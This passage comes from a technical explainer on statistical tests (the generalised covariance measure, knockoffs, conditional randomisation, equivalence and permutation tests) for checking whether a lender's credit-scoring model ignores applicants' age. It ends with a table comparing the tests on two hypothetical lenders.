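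To see why, suppose the digits of the postcode index from the tenth decimal place onwards encode the applicant's age. The exact index would then reveal the age, so age would add no information. Yet in any realistic sample, the data would look the same as if those digits were random and age did matter. A test that must never wrongly report dependence in the first case therefore can't report dependence with confidence at all.

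The theorem does not apply if postcode has only a few possible values. A lender that groups postcodes into 20 districts can test whether age and repayment are independent within each district and combine the results. But this does not test whether age helps to predict repayment once the exact postcode is known, because age may help within a district only by revealing the exact postcode.

For continuous inputs, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, which replaces assumptions about the whole distribution with assumptions about two regressions.

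1. Predict age from postcode and keep the errors.
2. Predict repayment from postcode and keep the errors.
3. Multiply each applicant's two errors, and divide the average of these products by its standard error.

If age is irrelevant and both regressions are accurate enough, the result is approximately standard normal. The product of the regressions' mean squared errors in estimating the true averages must shrink faster than 1/n, so with 10,000 applicants it should be well below 0.0001. Kernel ridge regression can meet this condition when the true averages are functions that the kernel can generate.

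Correlation weakens this test much as it weakens linear ARD. The test also misses some effects however much data we collect. For example, if the youngest and oldest applicants repay best, so that Y = x₁² − 1 + noise, the average product of the two sets of errors is zero at any correlation between the inputs.

### Knockoffs

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) allows any relationship between the inputs and the outcome, but assumes that the analyst knows the joint distribution of the inputs. This assumption may suit a lender that has millions of application forms but few repayment records.

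Their method compares each input with its knockoff. Swapping any input with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. For the lender, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a standard normal number e for each applicant, without looking at repayment, and calculate the two knockoffs:

   x̃₁ = 0.95x₂ − 0.05x₁ + 0.44e
   x̃₂ = 0.95x₁ − 0.05x₂ + 0.44e

   The knockoff of age has a correlation of 0.9 with postcode, just as age does, and a correlation of 0.8 with age itself.
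2. Fit a lasso that predicts repayment from all four columns.
3. For each input, subtract the absolute coefficient of its knockoff from its own absolute coefficient. Call the difference Wⱼ. If the input is irrelevant, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

   (1 + number of inputs with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

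   and select the inputs with Wⱼ ≥ t.

The negative values give a rough estimate of how many irrelevant inputs have passed the threshold by chance. Candès and colleagues prove that the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected is at most q, for any sample size. Applying knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease yielded twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

A lender who wants to certify that age is irrelevant needs a limit on false exclusions instead. With two inputs, the fraction in step 4 is always at least ½, so at q = 0.1 the procedure always excludes both, even if age determines repayment. To select any inputs at q = 0.1, it needs at least ten to pass the threshold.

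Candès and colleagues also describe a conditional randomisation test for a single input. The analyst draws a column of artificial ages from the distribution of age given postcode, which here is normal with mean 0.9x₂ and variance 0.19, then recalculates a measure of age's importance using that column. The analyst repeats this many times. If 29 of 999 artificial columns look at least as important as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 29)/(1 + 999) = 0.03. The test requires no model of repayment, but correlation still reduces its power because the artificial ages closely resemble the real ones.

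### Showing that an effect is small

The null hypothesis in the tests of predictive irrelevance described so far is that age is irrelevant. A test may fail to reject it simply because the data are too weak to reveal an effect. With 100 applicants, a correlation of 0.99 and an age effect of 0.2, a standard test at the 5% level detects the effect only 6% of the time.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as a margin m, which the analyst chooses before seeing the data. The analyst then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the effect and concludes that the effect is smaller than m if the whole interval lies between −m and m. If the true effect is m or more, the analyst will reach this wrong conclusion at most 5% of the time.

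The test also needs enough data to succeed when age is irrelevant. The table shows how many applicants it needs for an 80% chance of success in the linear model, with a noise variance of 1 and no effect of age.

| Correlation | Margin of 0.1 | Margin of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 860 | 3,400 |
| 0.9 | 4,500 | 18,000 |
| 0.99 | 43,000 | 172,000 |

The lender can avoid needing more applicants when inputs are correlated by setting the margin on predictive value instead of the coefficient. If age has an effect of a₁ beyond postcode, adding age to the model reduces the mean squared error by a₁²(1 − ρ²). With about 8,600 applicants, the test has an 80% chance of showing that adding age would reduce the error by less than 0.1% of the noise variance, whatever the correlation. This test matches the definition of predictive irrelevance more closely, but it supports a weaker claim about the coefficient,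 since at ρ = 0.99 it allows an age effect of up to 0.22.

These calculations cover only linear effects. To rule out a U-shaped effect, the analyst has to include curved terms and set a margin for their combined predictive value. The theorem of Shah and Peters implies that the analyst will always have to assume something about the shape of the relationships.

### Predicting age from the score

To test output independence, an auditor tries to predict applicants' ages from their scores. This requires the scores and true ages, but not the model's formula or repayment data. The auditor fits the predictor on some applicants and measures its accuracy on others, because a flexible predictor can appear accurate on the data used to fit it.

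When f = x₂, the score explains ρ² = 81% of the variance in age. It predicts age only through postcode, so the auditor should not adjust for postcode.

Unlike conditional independence, plain independence can be tested without strong assumptions. Shah and Peters note that a permutation test always controls the false alarm rate. The auditor shuffles the ages relative to the scores many times and counts how often the shuffled ages are at least as predictable as the real ones.

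Trying to predict age from the score can miss a dependence between them. Suppose the score is x₂² − 1. It is uncorrelated with age, and the best prediction of age from it is always the average age. But a high score means that the postcode index is far from average, so the applicant is probably much younger or much older than average. A predictor of whether age is far from average would detect this. Failure to predict age is therefore evidence only against the patterns that the predictor can detect. A claim of independence also needs a margin again, because even with 1,000 held-out applicants and no true correlation, a 90% confidence interval for the correlation between score and age extends about 0.05 either side of the estimate.

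Little and colleagues measure how much each input contributes to differences in outcomes between groups by retraining the model with that input shuffled or removed and recording how much the difference changes. They warn that shuffling may miss an input's contribution when the input is correlated with both other inputs and group membership. Because both versions retrain the model, they show what would happen if the inputs changed, not how much the deployed model's scores reveal.

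### The tests applied to two lenders

The table applies the tests to two lenders with 5,000 applicants each and a noise variance of 1. Lender A uses the score f = x₂, although age affects repayment, which is x₁ + x₂ + noise. Lender B uses f = x₂ − 0.9x₁, although age does not affect repayment, which is x₂ + noise. Lender A's model is invariant to age, and lender B's is not. Age is predictively irrelevant and independent of the score only for lender B.

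| Test | Sense of "ignores" | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise age by one standard deviation | Output invariance | Score unchanged | Score falls by 0.9 |
| Formal bound on that change | Output invariance | 0 | 0.9 |
| Shuffle age, measure change in output (τ′) | Output invariance | 0 | 0.81 |
| Redraw age given postcode, same measure | Output invariance, but shrinks with correlation | 0 | 0.15 |
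| Shuffle age, measure change in error | None reliably | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of age for an applicant of average age | None reliably | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised covariance measure, typical value | Predictive irrelevance | 26 | 0 |
| Equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 | Predictive irrelevance | Almost never passes | Passes 85% of the time |
| Knockoffs with q = 0.1 | Relevance only | Age never selected | Age never selected |
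| Variance in age that the score explains | Output independence | 81% | 0% |
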